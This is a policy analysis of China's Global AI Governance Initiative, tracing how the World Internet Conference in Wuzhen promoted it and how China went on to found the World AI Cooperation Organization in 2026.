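# The World Internet Conference and China's Global AI Governance Initiative

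## The conference and the October 2023 Initiative

The Global AI Governance Initiative (the Initiative) is a short statement of how China thinks countries should govern artificial intelligence together. China published it in October 2023, and the World Internet Conference (WIC), a Beijing-based body best known for its yearly summit in the town of Wuzhen, has promoted it since. China has followed it with training plans for developing countries and a new intergovernmental organization in Shanghai, but it is unclear whether any of this has changed what other governments do.

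### From annual event to organization

The WIC started in 2014 as the Wuzhen Summit, an annual event in Zhejiang province, near Shanghai. Its hosts were the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which is the national internet regulator, and the Zhejiang provincial government. More than a thousand people attend in a typical year, but only by invitation, according to Grace Yang's *World Internet Conference and China's Promotion of Cyber Sovereignty* (2024). On 12 July 2022 the organizers turned the event into a permanent body with headquarters in Beijing, and the summit became its annual meeting. The World AI Conference (WAIC), despite its similar name, is a separate annual event in Shanghai.

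The World Internet Conference (2024) lists six founders: GSMA, the trade association of mobile phone operators; CNCERT, China's national computer emergency response team; the China Internet Network Information Center (CNNIC), which runs the .cn domain; the technology companies Alibaba and Tencent; and Zhejiang Lab, a research institute. All except GSMA are Chinese. John Hoffman, chief executive of GSMA's commercial arm, joined the conference's first council, as China Daily reported in *President welcomes founding of World Internet Conference as international body* (2022).

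The WIC calls itself an international organization. In diplomacy, that term usually means a body that states create by treaty, such as the World Health Organization, whose member governments take on obligations. The WIC, however, has no membership category for states. In a June 2024 membership notice, the World Internet Conference (2024) listed six categories: founders, senior members, ordinary members, individuals, non-profit institutions, and "cooperation members", which are small and medium-sized companies from developing countries other than China. About 100 organizations, companies and individuals from 20 countries had joined by the founding, and the WIC later counted 190 members from around 40 countries. A General Assembly of members meets every five years, a Council runs the organization between meetings, and a Secretariat does the daily work. Ministers and even prime ministers speak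 at Wuzhen, but because states are not members, nothing the WIC adopts can bind their governments.

The WIC has no member states, but it is not independent of the Chinese state. Li, in *China's World Internet Conference goes 'international'*, reported that Zhuang Rongwen, the director of the CAC, would head the new body, and the World Internet Conference (2023) still named him as its chair in October 2023. Huang Kunming, the head of the Communist Party's Publicity Department, spoke at the founding ceremony, according to Xinhua's *World Internet Conference Inaugural Ceremony Held in Beijing* (2022). The bodies officially credited with the conference have since changed somewhat. Xinhua's *2026年世界互联网大会乌镇峰会将于11月2日至5日举行* (2026) lists the WIC as host of the 2026 summit, the Zhejiang government as organizer, and GSMA and two United Nations bodies as supporters, and does not mention the CAC.

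### Cyber sovereignty and the argument over Wuzhen

Since its first summit, the WIC has been a platform for cyber sovereignty, the principle that each state may govern the internet within its borders as it chooses. The principle predates the conference. In 2011, according to LSE's *China as an emerging norm entrepreneur in cyber governance* (2024), China, Russia and other members of the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, a Eurasian security grouping, presented the UN with a draft code of conduct that stressed respect for sovereignty. Most Western states rejected it, and the group submitted a new version in 2015.

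The first attempt to win support for cyber sovereignty at Wuzhen came during the 2014 summit, when someone slipped a draft declaration endorsing the idea under the doors of attendees' hotel rooms shortly before midnight. Few people signed the declaration, and the organizers did not mention it on the final day.

Xi Jinping, China's president, made the case in person the next year. *Remarks by H.E. Xi Jinping President of the People's Republic of China* (Xi, 2015) started from sovereign equality, the UN Charter rule that all states have the same legal standing, and applied it to the internet. He argued that each country has the right to choose its own path of development and model of regulation, and to take part in international rule-making as an equal. No country should pursue "cyber hegemony" or interfere in others' internal affairs. Respect for cyber sovereignty was the first of his four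 principles; the others were peace and security, openness and cooperation, and good order. He added five proposals, on infrastructure, cultural exchange, the digital economy, security, and a fairer system of internet governance.

Xi called the goal a "community of shared future in cyberspace", which Chinese officials now usually translate as a "community with a shared future in cyberspace". It adapts his wider foreign-policy slogan about the shared future of mankind. The phrase is vague on its own, and Yang treats the four principles and five proposals as its definition. In a ten-year review, the World Internet Conference claimed that the idea has grown from a Chinese initiative into "an international consensus". That claim is hard to reconcile with what Yang describes as a de facto boycott of the conference by the major Western countries.

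The dispute is mostly about who makes the rules. Much of the internet's international management happens in "multistakeholder" bodies, where companies, engineers and campaign groups sit alongside governments. These include ICANN, which coordinates domain names, and the Internet Governance Forum, a yearly meeting under the UN. China prefers a "multilateral" system in which states lead. Xi's 2015 speech still allowed companies, technical communities, non-government institutions and individual citizens to be consulted, so on paper the two systems differ mainly in whether governments rank above the other participants.

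According to the internet policy specialist Konstantinos Komaitis, civil society groups are in practice neither invited to Wuzhen nor welcome there. His *Protecting the open internet from China's latest governance body*, written for the American think tank Brookings after the 2022 founding, argued that Beijing hoped the new organization would displace the multistakeholder bodies and spread authoritarian controls on information. David Bandurski's *Taking China's Global Cyber Body to Task*, published by the China Media Project in the week of the founding, went further. It predicted, based on how the Party usually works, that the CAC would run the secretariat from its own offices, making the WIC an arm of the Party's foreign propaganda with foreign executives and experts as token supporters. Zhuang's position at the top is consistent with that prediction but does not show who staffs the secretariat.

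Komaitis also doubted that the plan would work. He pointed out that China still depended on ICANN and similar bodies to advance its agenda, and that very few governments were willing to accept its entire model of the internet. He worried that they would instead adopt parts of it, by buying surveillance technology and network equipment or copying regulations, until those parts were too embedded to remove.

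The WIC gives a more benign account of its purpose. It describes itself as a platform for "extensive consultation, joint contribution and shared benefits", with missions that include narrowing the digital divide, dialogue on internet governance, and cooperation on security. An editorial from China Daily (2022), which the WIC carried on its website, more bluntly called the founding a victory for multilateralism and argued that all countries together should agree the rules of cyberspace, "not one single country". Supporters and critics both think the WIC exists to move rule-making towards states. They disagree about whether that would free developing countries from American dominance or let governments censor, and it could well do both.

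For a study in the *ELTE Law Journal*, Yang collected the WIC's official documents and 906 reports mentioning the conference from the global edition of China Daily, the state's main English-language newspaper, from January 2014 to August 2023. She used software to count words and phrases, measure the tone of the reports and track how usage changed over time. In the newspaper reports, "security" appeared 931 times, "government" 610, "sovereignty" 179, "freedom" 67 and "democracy" 15. "Multistakeholder" and "human right" did not appear at all.

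Yang also pieced together a list of the governments that regularly take part, since no full list is public. Most belong to the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of 120 mainly developing states that grew out of decolonization and refused to side with either Cold War bloc. Xi's four principles resemble the movement's language, which stresses sovereignty and non-interference. Yang concludes that China describes cyber sovereignty in terms these governments already accept, and that it uses the conference to build partnerships with them.

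The match between the language and the guest list is persuasive, but the word counts are weaker evidence. "Sovereignty" appears about once in every five articles, far behind "technology" at 1,462 uses, so most of the coverage is about business and gadgets. The zero counts may also be an artefact, because a program that counts single words will never find a two-word phrase, and many writers hyphenate "multi-stakeholder". Yang suggests that the conference is already influencing global rules, and notes that 52 of the 119 countries that backed a 2018 UN resolution on state behaviour online were frequent attendees. But governments that already liked the idea would both attend the conference and vote for the resolution. She acknowledges that the study does not examine whether the promotion works.

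### The launch in Beijing

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 in Beijing, in his opening speech to the third Belt and Road Forum, a summit for countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The CAC released the text (Digital Watch, *China launches global AI governance initiative*). The same day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs presented it as one of a group of Chinese proposals that already included the Global Development, Global Security and Global Civilization Initiatives (*Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

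Xi promoted the Initiative in a speech to the Wuzhen Summit three weeks after its launch, which took place elsewhere. The WIC does not appear in the Initiative's text. The CAC, whose director also chaired the conference, connected the two at the start.

China then took the text to the United Nations. In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, its ambassador there, Zhang Jun (2023), sent the Initiative to the Secretary-General "for your reference" and asked that it be circulated. It became General Assembly document A/78/565, which does not mean the Assembly endorsed it, because member states can have letters circulated without a vote.

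### What the Initiative contains

China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published the official English version as *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023). It has a short preamble and eleven unnumbered clauses of a few sentences each. In the preamble, China asks countries to put equal emphasis on development and security. Xi had also paired the two at Wuzhen in 2015, when he compared them to the wings of a bird. The first clause is a general statement about human wellbeing that includes support for using AI on problems such as climate change and biodiversity loss.

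The second clause applies cyber sovereignty to AI. Under it, countries should respect each other's sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws" when they supply AI products and services abroad. Taken literally, this would require an American company offering a chatbot in China to follow Chinese censorship rules, just as a Chinese company in Europe would have to follow European privacy law. China also opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation, or intervene in another country's internal affairs, "social systems and social order". Many governments would support a rule against covert influence campaigns, but "social order" is vague enough that a government could stretch it to cover foreign criticism.

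In the third clause, China asks countries to develop AI for good, respect international law and work together against misuse by terrorists and organized criminals. It also asks all countries, "especially major countries", to be prudent with military AI. The clause does not prohibit any weapon or use.

The fourth clause is the most pointed. It starts from the principle that every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. China calls for countries to share knowledge and to make AI technologies available to the public under open-source terms, meaning that others may use and modify them freely. It then lists what it opposes:

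- drawing "ideological lines" or forming "exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries from developing AI
- using "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" to put up barriers or interrupt the worldwide supply of AI components

China does not name the United States in this clause, but US export controls are the obvious target. The day before the launch, the US Commerce Department announced tighter limits on sales of advanced AI chips to China, as the International Business Times reported. CSET (2023), a research centre at Georgetown University, described the aim as cutting off China's access to the chips needed for high-end AI development. One day is too short for the clause to be a reply to those rules, but the grievance went back at least to the first round of controls in October 2022. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* interprets a Chinese complaint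 about "exclusive small clubs" at the UN Security Council in July 2023 as a reference to the same restrictions. The Global Times, a Chinese state media outlet, openly contrasted the Initiative with "arbitrary" American restrictions on AI chips.

Together, the second and fourth clauses suit China. The fourth opposes barriers, which would include withholding chips from other countries, while the second protects a country's sovereign right to block foreign AI services that break its speech laws. The open-source line is harder to explain by self-interest alone, since it would apply to Chinese developers too. The foreign ministry did not include it in its list of the Initiative's "core components" on the day of the launch.

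The next four clauses are the most conventional. In the fifth, on safety, China proposes a system for testing and assessing AI by level of risk, with different rules for different tiers and categories. It also says developers should make their systems easier to explain and predict, ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and build technology that others can review, monitor and trace. The sixth clause covers privacy and data security, the seventh covers discrimination on grounds such as ethnicity, belief and gender, and the eighth covers ethical guidelines and reviews.

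Little of this was controversial. The Institute of Geoeconomics' *How AI fits into China's raft of global initiatives* notes that about two weeks later China agreed to the Bletchley Declaration at the British government's AI Safety Summit. The United States also signed. That declaration also mentions human oversight, explainability, fairness, privacy and bias, so the two governments had endorsed much the same list on these points. The Initiative leaves the harder questions open, with no definition of a risk tier, no test that a system must pass and no explanation of how anyone would keep a very capable system under human control.

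In the ninth clause, China says countries should reach agreement gradually and by consensus, with wide participation and "full respect for differences in policies and practices among countries". It also encourages "multiple stakeholders", a phrase the other camp uses, to take part. But consensus usually lets any one participant block a decision, which protects a government that fears being outvoted. In the tenth clause, China encourages the use of AI itself to prevent AI risks.

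In the last clause, China calls for developing countries to have more representation and a stronger voice in AI governance, and for other countries to help them close the gap in AI and in the capacity to govern it. China also supports discussions "within the United Nations framework" on an international institution to govern AI, but does not commit to a particular institution or specify its powers, members or funding. The clause is not a plan for the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), the intergovernmental body that China proposed in July 2025.

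None of the eleven clauses is binding, even on China, and a government could endorse them all without changing any of its laws. China introduces them as things it "would like to suggest", and nearly all the verbs that follow are "should", "oppose" or "support". The only "must" applies to the principle of developing AI for good. No government had to sign the text, and it sets no deadlines, reporting requirements or penalties for ignoring it.

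## How the conference promoted the Initiative, 2023 to 2025

In early November 2023, about two weeks after the CAC published the Initiative, Gao Lin, who headed the regulator's Cybersecurity Coordination Bureau, presented a plan for promoting it. He spoke at a standards week run by TC260, the committee that writes China's national cybersecurity standards. According to SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, he proposed using the Initiative as a guide for developing standards, making it a key part of international cooperation, organizing research and discussion on it at major events, and promoting it "across various platforms and occasions".

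SESEC's summary of the plan does not mention the WIC, but the Wuzhen conference, chaired by the CAC's director, was an obvious place to start. The next summit opened on 8 November. Over the following two years, speakers repeated the Initiative on stage, working groups turned some of its ideas into reports and proposals on standards, and the organizers brought in foreign experts and UN officials. Surprisingly, much of this work makes little explicit mention of the Initiative.

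### On the stage

Xi opened the 2023 summit by video and mentioned the Initiative in one sentence. According to the official summary, *Xi Jinping Delivers a Video Speech at the Opening Ceremony* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), he offered to work "with all parties" to implement it and to promote the safe development of AI. The offer came at the end of a passage on security, after he had called for respect for cyber sovereignty and opposed hegemony, "bloc confrontation" and an arms race in cyberspace. He was treating AI as an extension of the internet doctrine he had presented at Wuzhen in 2015. The Initiative contains no obligations, and the summary does not explain what implementing it would involve.

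The link to sovereignty reached the outside press. The South China Morning Post, a Hong Kong newspaper, put AI and cyber sovereignty together in the headline of *President Xi Jinping tells Chinese internet conference he seeks keen eye* (2023).

The theme of the 2024 summit, "Embracing a People-Centered and AI-for-Good Digital Future", borrowed two of the Initiative's phrases. Xi sent another video message, and Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang gave the keynote speech. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a UN agency, summarized both in *Embracing a People-Centered and AI-for-Good Digital Future* (2024). The summary doesn't mention the Initiative, but it is short and may have left out a reference to it.

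Chinese officials also presented the Initiative outside Wuzhen. At an international forum in 2025, a speaker from the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies discussed China's implementation of the Initiative and invited the audience to that year's summit, according to Digital Watch's *Strengthen Digital Governance and International Cooperation to Build an Inclusive Digital Future*. In November 2025, the Chinese government, not the conference, submitted the Initiative to a panel of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development as its contribution on AI (China, 2025).

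The conference's own publicity promoted the Initiative less strongly. Before the 2025 summit, China Daily (2025) listed the WIC's AI milestones since 2023, including a dialogue on "digital civilization", the generative AI report and the founding of the AI Committee, but did not include the Initiative. The newspaper's reports on the committee's founding and its 2025 plenary do not mention it either. These omissions would be odd if the WIC's main job had been to spread the Initiative's name.

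### The generative AI report of 2023

On the second day of the 2023 summit, the WIC released a study of generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or other content). A working group of companies, universities and standards bodies contributed to it. All seven editors came from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under the industry ministry.

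The World Internet Conference's *Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023) is mostly about the technology and its benefits and risks, but some of it concerns poorer countries. It notes, for example, that most software mainly supports English, which makes it harder for the more than 420 million people who speak Arabic to build their own models.

The editors gave the Initiative one sentence, in a chapter on what governments were doing, alongside Canada's proposed AI law, the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a British white paper. Timing probably explains much of the brevity, since the footnotes show that the editors consulted many of their online sources in September 2023, a month before the Initiative existed.

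The group also published ten points of agreement separately, as the *Consensus on Developing Responsible Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The *Consensus* does not name the Initiative but includes several of its ideas: balancing development with security, keeping humans in control, making systems explainable, protecting privacy, avoiding discrimination and encouraging open-source models. It does not mention sovereignty, exclusive groups, interrupted supply chains or a UN institution.

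Some of the ten points are more technical than anything in the Initiative. The group recommended research on "value alignment", the problem of getting AI systems to follow human intentions and ethics. It also recommended red-team testing, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses, and regulatory "sandboxes", where developers can experiment under supervision.

The group's paper on responsible generative AI kept the parts of the Initiative that Western governments already accepted and left out the parts aimed at the United States. The group included staff of IBM China, Intel China, Cisco and the British Standards Institution (BSI), who would have found it hard to sign a complaint about American export controls. But the omissions may not have been a concession to them, because a paper on this subject has less room for geopolitics than a diplomatic statement.

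A year later, fifteen Chinese institutions jointly launched the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences' *Research Report on Global AI Governance* (2024). National sovereignty comes first among both its ten key issues and its principles. The institutions also criticized attempts to "draw ideological lines, build exclusive blocs, and create development barriers", wording that is almost the same as the Initiative's fourth clause.

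### The AI Committee and its standards report

The WIC founded its Specialized Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the AI Committee) at Wuzhen on 20 November 2024, as its first permanent specialized branch. China Daily reported that the committee had over 170 members from AI organizations, think tanks, research institutes, professional associations and companies. Wang Jian, the founder of Alibaba Cloud and president of Zhejiang Lab, became chief chair. Of the five other chairs, three were Chinese: Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University, the AI safety researcher Zeng Yi, and Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360. The other two were Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, and Schahram Dustdar of TU Wien in Austria.

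The committee divided its work into three programmes, on standards, on safety and governance, and on industry. By November 2025 it had more than 190 members and had held over ten meetings that year, according to China Daily (2025). It had also produced three pieces of research. In the one on sustainable development, it called for working with low- and middle-income countries on affordable models of capacity building, according to a summary in China Daily. Capacity building here means help for countries that lack the skills, computing power, data or institutions to use and govern AI. The committee released the other two pieces, on standards and on safety, at the 2025 summit.

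Technical standards are agreed specifications for building, testing or managing a product. Companies often follow them voluntarily, but compliance can become close to compulsory when a law refers to them, as the EU's AI Act does. Standards are issued by bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, and not by the AI Committee.

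John Higgins, who leads the International Association of AI Governance, presented the committee's report on standards on 9 November. His association had worked on it with CAICT. China Daily (2025) listed the four problems it identified:

- technology changes faster than standards bodies can work
- AI supply chains involve so many industries that agreement is difficult
- the major economies have different ideas about governance
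- countries in the Global South, the developing world as a diplomatic grouping, take little part in setting standards

The World Internet Conference's *Global Artificial Intelligence Standards Development Report* (2025) makes mild recommendations that few people in the field would object to. It mainly calls for cooperation, with international bodies coordinating, governments recognizing each other's standards, companies contributing technology, and research institutes doing the basic science and training people.

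The full Chinese text, *全球人工智能标准发展报告* (2025), describes the Initiative as China's "calling card" for AI standardization worldwide. It says China issued its AI Safety Governance Framework, a more detailed document on risks and countermeasures, in September 2024 and revised it a year later to implement the Initiative fully. It calls the Initiative and the Framework a "double helix" for taking Chinese governance ideas abroad.

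This is the clearest sign that Gao's plan had any effect. At a TC260 event, he had proposed using the Initiative to guide standards, and ten months later TC260 released the first version of the framework. But the framework is a Chinese committee's document, and the WIC's role was to describe it to an international audience. That audience was limited at first because, as SESEC noted in *Global AI Standards Development Report Released in China in 2025*, the report came out in Chinese.

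The same Chinese text suggests how such a document might spread to other countries. Developing countries, short of money and expertise, tend to adopt international standards or the mature standards of another economy. A country with a complete set of standards ready to copy would therefore have an advantage, regardless of what diplomats agreed. The text does not draw that conclusion for China, and nothing in the parts on the Global South shows a government adopting a Chinese AI standard because of the conference. In May 2026 the committee was still at the discussion stage, gathering over 30 experts in Beijing to discuss opportunities and challenges in developing international standards for responsible AI (World Internet Conference, 2026).

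### The proposal for a UN-centred safety framework

Zeng Yi and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a University of Cambridge researcher who co-led the programme with him, presented the World Internet Conference's safety report, *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance*, on 8 November 2025 (China Daily (2025)). In it, the committee starts from the premise that AI risks cross borders and that no country can control them alone. Among these risks it includes the loss of human control over very capable systems, which it treats as a potential threat to human survival. The report goes much further than the Initiative, which calls for human control of AI but never mentions survival.

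The committee then argues that existing efforts are too fragmented and too exclusive. Of the UN's 193 member states, it notes, only seven had taken part in all of seven major AI governance initiatives, and 118 had taken part in none. It looks for models in other fields, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections, the scientific assessments of the UN's climate panel and the World Trade Organization's system for settling disputes. It warns against copying any of them directly, because AI changes faster and spreads more widely, but its main proposals borrow from them heavily:

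- joint monitoring and testing of the most advanced AI models, with companies obliged to assess risks and share what they find
- emergency procedures for suspending hazardous research, restricting money flows or halting a dangerous deployment
- regular public reviews of whether governments keep their commitments
- development funds, technology transfer and debt relief to help poorer countries build their own AI capacity
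- a UN platform with a mandate from the General Assembly, powers to set standards and oversee compliance, and binding obligations that states would accept gradually through treaties

The committee cites the Initiative once, in a list of national policies, next to the AI Safety Governance Framework and China's 2025 Global AI Governance Action Plan. The Initiative's influence is easier to see in the committee's call for equal rights to develop and use AI, respect for sovereignty, a stronger voice for developing countries, and a central role for the UN. The committee also attacks "small cliques", export controls and "technological blockades". This time, a mixed group of Chinese and foreign experts included the complaints about American policy.

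Binding obligations and outside review are new, and they are hard to reconcile with the Initiative. A body that could publicly assess a government's compliance, or help stop research on that government's territory, would limit the sovereignty that the Initiative protects. The committee asks for both and does not resolve the conflict.

It has a similar difficulty with chips. It condemns export controls but also wants international rules for computing power and other critical resources, to stop misuse "at the source". The two positions are compatible if it objects to one country deciding alone who gets the technology. But a multilateral body might well deny chips to somebody too, and the committee does not discuss whom.

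Surprisingly, the committee also describes campaign groups and the public as "essential oversight forces" that should do independent research and monitor how governments carry out policy. Yet hardly any campaign groups are among the contributors, which fits Komaitis's complaint about Wuzhen.

None of this binds any government, but as policy work it adds more to the Initiative than any speech at Wuzhen. The Initiative supported only "discussions" of a UN institution, whereas this Chinese-led group described what one might do.

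### What foreign participants bring and get

How the committee drafts its reports gives some support to Bandurski's prediction of token foreign supporters. All fourteen people in the safety report's writing group came from Chinese institutions or from the WIC. The standards report had a writing team of seven, five from CAICT and two from the WIC. The foreigners are listed as co-leads or contributors. In the safety report, "contributor" covers anyone who supplied content or comments, so readers cannot tell whether a foreign contributor wrote a chapter or only sent comments.

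State media have also presented joint work as China's. In *China releases research paper on developing responsible generative AI* (2023), the Global Times cited unnamed observers in calling the 2023 report "a fresh effort from China", and mentioned the Initiative a few paragraphs later. It did not mention the working group's foreign members.

The WIC says, as one would expect, that it builds "consensus, mutual trust, and collaboration" through dialogue. The contributor lists offer some evidence for a more modest version of that claim. Chris Brown of BSI and Yang Xiaoya of the ITU were in the 2023 working group and contributed to the 2025 standards report. Bernd Holznagel, a professor at Münster, contributed in 2023 and then to the safety report. Their repeated contributions suggest that they were interested in more than attending the conference in Wuzhen. SESEC, a project set up to follow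 Chinese standards, also got practical use from taking part. Its expert contributed to the standards report, which SESEC then summarized in English for European readers.

It is unclear whether the foreign members changed anything. The safety report's proposals for binding rules go well beyond the Initiative. They may have come from Ó hÉigeartaigh and the other foreign members, but they could just as easily have come from Zeng, who had served on the UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI.

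UN officials have also used the conference to promote their own work. In his video message to the 2024 summit, Li Junhua, the UN's Under-Secretary-General for Economic and Social Affairs, invited the audience to the next Internet Governance Forum, which had the theme "Building Our Multistakeholder Digital Future" (United Nations, *2024 World Internet Conference Wuzhen Summit*, 2024). The forum is one of the multistakeholder bodies that critics accuse the conference of trying to displace. Li did not mention the Initiative, but he gave the organizers praise they could use by telling them that their results would "certainly be valuable inputs" to the forum.

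WIPO went further by supporting the summit and co-hosting a forum on responsible AI with partners including the website of the People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. Liu Hua, the director of WIPO's China office, spoke there mostly about patents and copyright, which are WIPO's ordinary business. The speech was hardly an endorsement of Chinese AI policy.

The same visit can lend the conference respectability and give the visitor useful contacts. China's gain is more certain, because it gets some benefit just from having a foreign name on a programme or report. The visitor's gain depends on how frank the Chinese experts are in meetings, and the published accounts give little beyond topics and speakers. Foreigners can also meet the same people elsewhere. Chinese companies send experts to ISO and the ITU, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together senior scientists from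 China and the West to discuss extreme risks. Taking part in the WIC is probably worthwhile for someone who needs to know what CAICT or the CAC is planning, but less so for a scientist who mainly wants to talk about safety.

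## From principles to training plans and a new organization, 2024 to July 2026

The last clause of the Initiative contained two practical proposals: that other countries help developing ones catch up in AI, and that governments discuss creating an international institution to govern it. Over the next three years, China turned the first proposal into a UN resolution, two action plans and an offer of training. The second led to WAICO, which 29 countries agreed to establish in July 2026. Nearly all of this happened at the UN in New York or at the WAIC in Shanghai, rather than in Wuzhen.

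### Capacity building at the United Nations

On 1 July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/311, on international cooperation in AI capacity building. China drafted it and more than 140 countries co-sponsored it. Basu (2026), in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, an essay for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes the resolution as connecting AI with sustainable development and national sovereignty. The Initiative had made the same connection, but China had only circulated it at the UN by letter. Other governments approved the resolution by consensus, and not even the United States forced a vote. Approval committed them to little, since General Assembly resolutions of this kind are recommendations.

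In September 2024 China followed the resolution with its own plan, the AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All. The plan aimed to narrow the AI and digital divides and ensure that the Global South gets a fair share of the benefits, according to China Daily's *China proposes global cooperation body on AI* (2025). It covers five areas: digital infrastructure, the use of AI in industry, training and public understanding of AI, data, and safety.

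That December, China and Zambia launched the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-Building. A "group of friends" at the UN is an informal set of countries that promote a shared cause, without a treaty or dues. This one holds seminars and other events. Basu puts its size at eighty, but that total includes UN entities, so fewer than eighty governments belong.

### The proposal of July 2025

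Premier Li Qiang proposed what became WAICO on 26 July 2025, in his opening speech at that year's WAIC. He argued that AI governance was fragmented and that countries needed a broadly agreed framework. Ma Zhaoxu, a senior foreign ministry official, said the organization would start by drafting technical and ethical guidelines and would admit any willing government, according to Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China to Counter Western Dominance*.

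The same conference issued a thirteen-point plan, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published in full as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). The plan is milder than the Initiative. It replaces the complaints about "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures" with a call to "reduce and remove technology barriers", but it still includes respect for national sovereignty.

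The twelfth point is the most specific about helping poorer countries. It encourages "leading countries in AI" to:

- build infrastructure and set up joint laboratories with developing countries
- run education and training programmes
- hold events that match suppliers of AI with customers
- create shared datasets
- set up platforms through which countries recognize each other's safety assessments

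The third item is trade promotion as much as aid, because China has many AI suppliers looking for customers. The plan contains no budget, deadline or target for any of the five items.

The plan calls the UN "the main channel" and supports two new UN mechanisms, a scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It does not mention the organization that Li proposed on the day of the plan's release. China Daily reported that the conference "adopted" the plan, while the foreign ministry wrote "published". Neither word shows that the visiting governments negotiated or agreed to the text.

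### What the WAICO agreement creates

Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, and representatives of 28 other countries signed the agreement founding WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before WAIC opened. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement defines WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization headquartered in Shanghai. Its purpose is to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, and to keep the technology "beneficial, safe and fair".

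SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* describes an organization in which a Council makes the decisions and a Secretariat carries them out. The Council can create working groups and subsidiary bodies, and can admit non-member states and other intergovernmental organizations as observers. Any state may join. WAICO had not settled its leadership when SESEC wrote. Beijing's degree of control over WAICO will depend on who runs the Secretariat, how the Council votes and who funds it.

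Unlike the WIC, WAICO is an international organization whose members are states, so governments could, in principle, accept obligations through it. Its first priorities are much less ambitious. SESEC lists three: capacity building, matching the supply of AI with demand, and supporting the UN's work on AI. The guidelines that Ma had put first a year earlier have become less prominent but have not disappeared. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), published by the RCC, a regional communications body to which six of the signatories belong, lists the harmonization of technical standards first among WAICO's functions.

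WAICO is also outside the UN system, as Caixin Global noted. The agreement follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but any group of states can write that into a treaty, and doing so does not give the General Assembly a say in WAICO's budget, staff or decisions. This is awkward for China, whose policy began with support for discussing an institution "within the United Nations framework". China could reply that it had only supported discussions there, and that the UN was free to set up its own panel and dialogue, which China backed. Still, China chose the venue, hosted the signing and will host the headquarters. A UN negotiation would have given the United States and Europe a part in designing the organization.

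António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, attended the signing and in a speech the next day called WAICO a "natural development" of the Initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). His endorsement was valuable to Chinese officials, but it could not bring WAICO into the UN system. He also said in the speech that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI.

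The WIC had no visible role in any of this. The foreign ministry's account of the signing does not mention the WIC, and the officials who dealt with the signatories came from that ministry, not the CAC. The AI Committee's safety report, published four months after Li's proposal, called for a platform at the UN, which is nearly the opposite of what China then built.

### Who signed, and whether the agreement is in force

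SESEC lists as members 29 original signatories and eight others that signed within about two weeks. Dominica signed on 30 July and the other seven on 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance.

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed on 30 or 31 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
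| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Cameroon, Congo Republic, Ethiopia, Kenya, Lesotho, Mozambique, Senegal, South Africa, Zambia | Sudan, Tanzania, Togo |
| Americas | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

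SESEC counts Russia as an Asian country, while other lists put it in Europe. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) calls all 29 original signatories countries of the Global South, a broad use of the term given that they include Russia, Belarus and Serbia. No Western country signed, according to The Decoder's *China's new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization is President Xi's clearest play*.

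SESEC also cites a Chinese institute's estimate that the 37 members have nearly half of the world's population and territory. The estimate is generous on population, since the members have about 3.3 billion people, or roughly 40 per cent of the world's total. China accounts for more than two-fifths of the members' population.

A government usually commits itself to a treaty by ratifying it, since signing shows only that it intends to join. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that China was the first country to ratify. He said the organization had 38 founding members, one more than the 37 on SESEC's list, but did not name the additional member. He also said it was still being set up, Xinhua reported. Such agreements normally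 take effect only after several countries have ratified them, so WAICO's was almost certainly not yet in force.

### The training offer

Xi Jinping opened the 2026 WAIC in person and offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over the next five years. Caixin Global reported that China also promised to deploy Mazu, an AI system that gives early warning of dangerous weather, in 30 countries, and to set up centres for cooperation on using AI with six regional groupings: the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), the Arab League, the African Union, the Latin American bloc CELAC, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (SCO) and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies.

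Five thousand places over five years is a thousand a year, or about 28 for each of the 36 other named members of WAICO if only they shared them. The offer is open to developing countries in general, so the average could be lower. That could help a small ministry where nobody understands AI procurement, but it would not train a national workforce. The value also depends on how long the courses are, since a place could mean a week of seminars or a degree.

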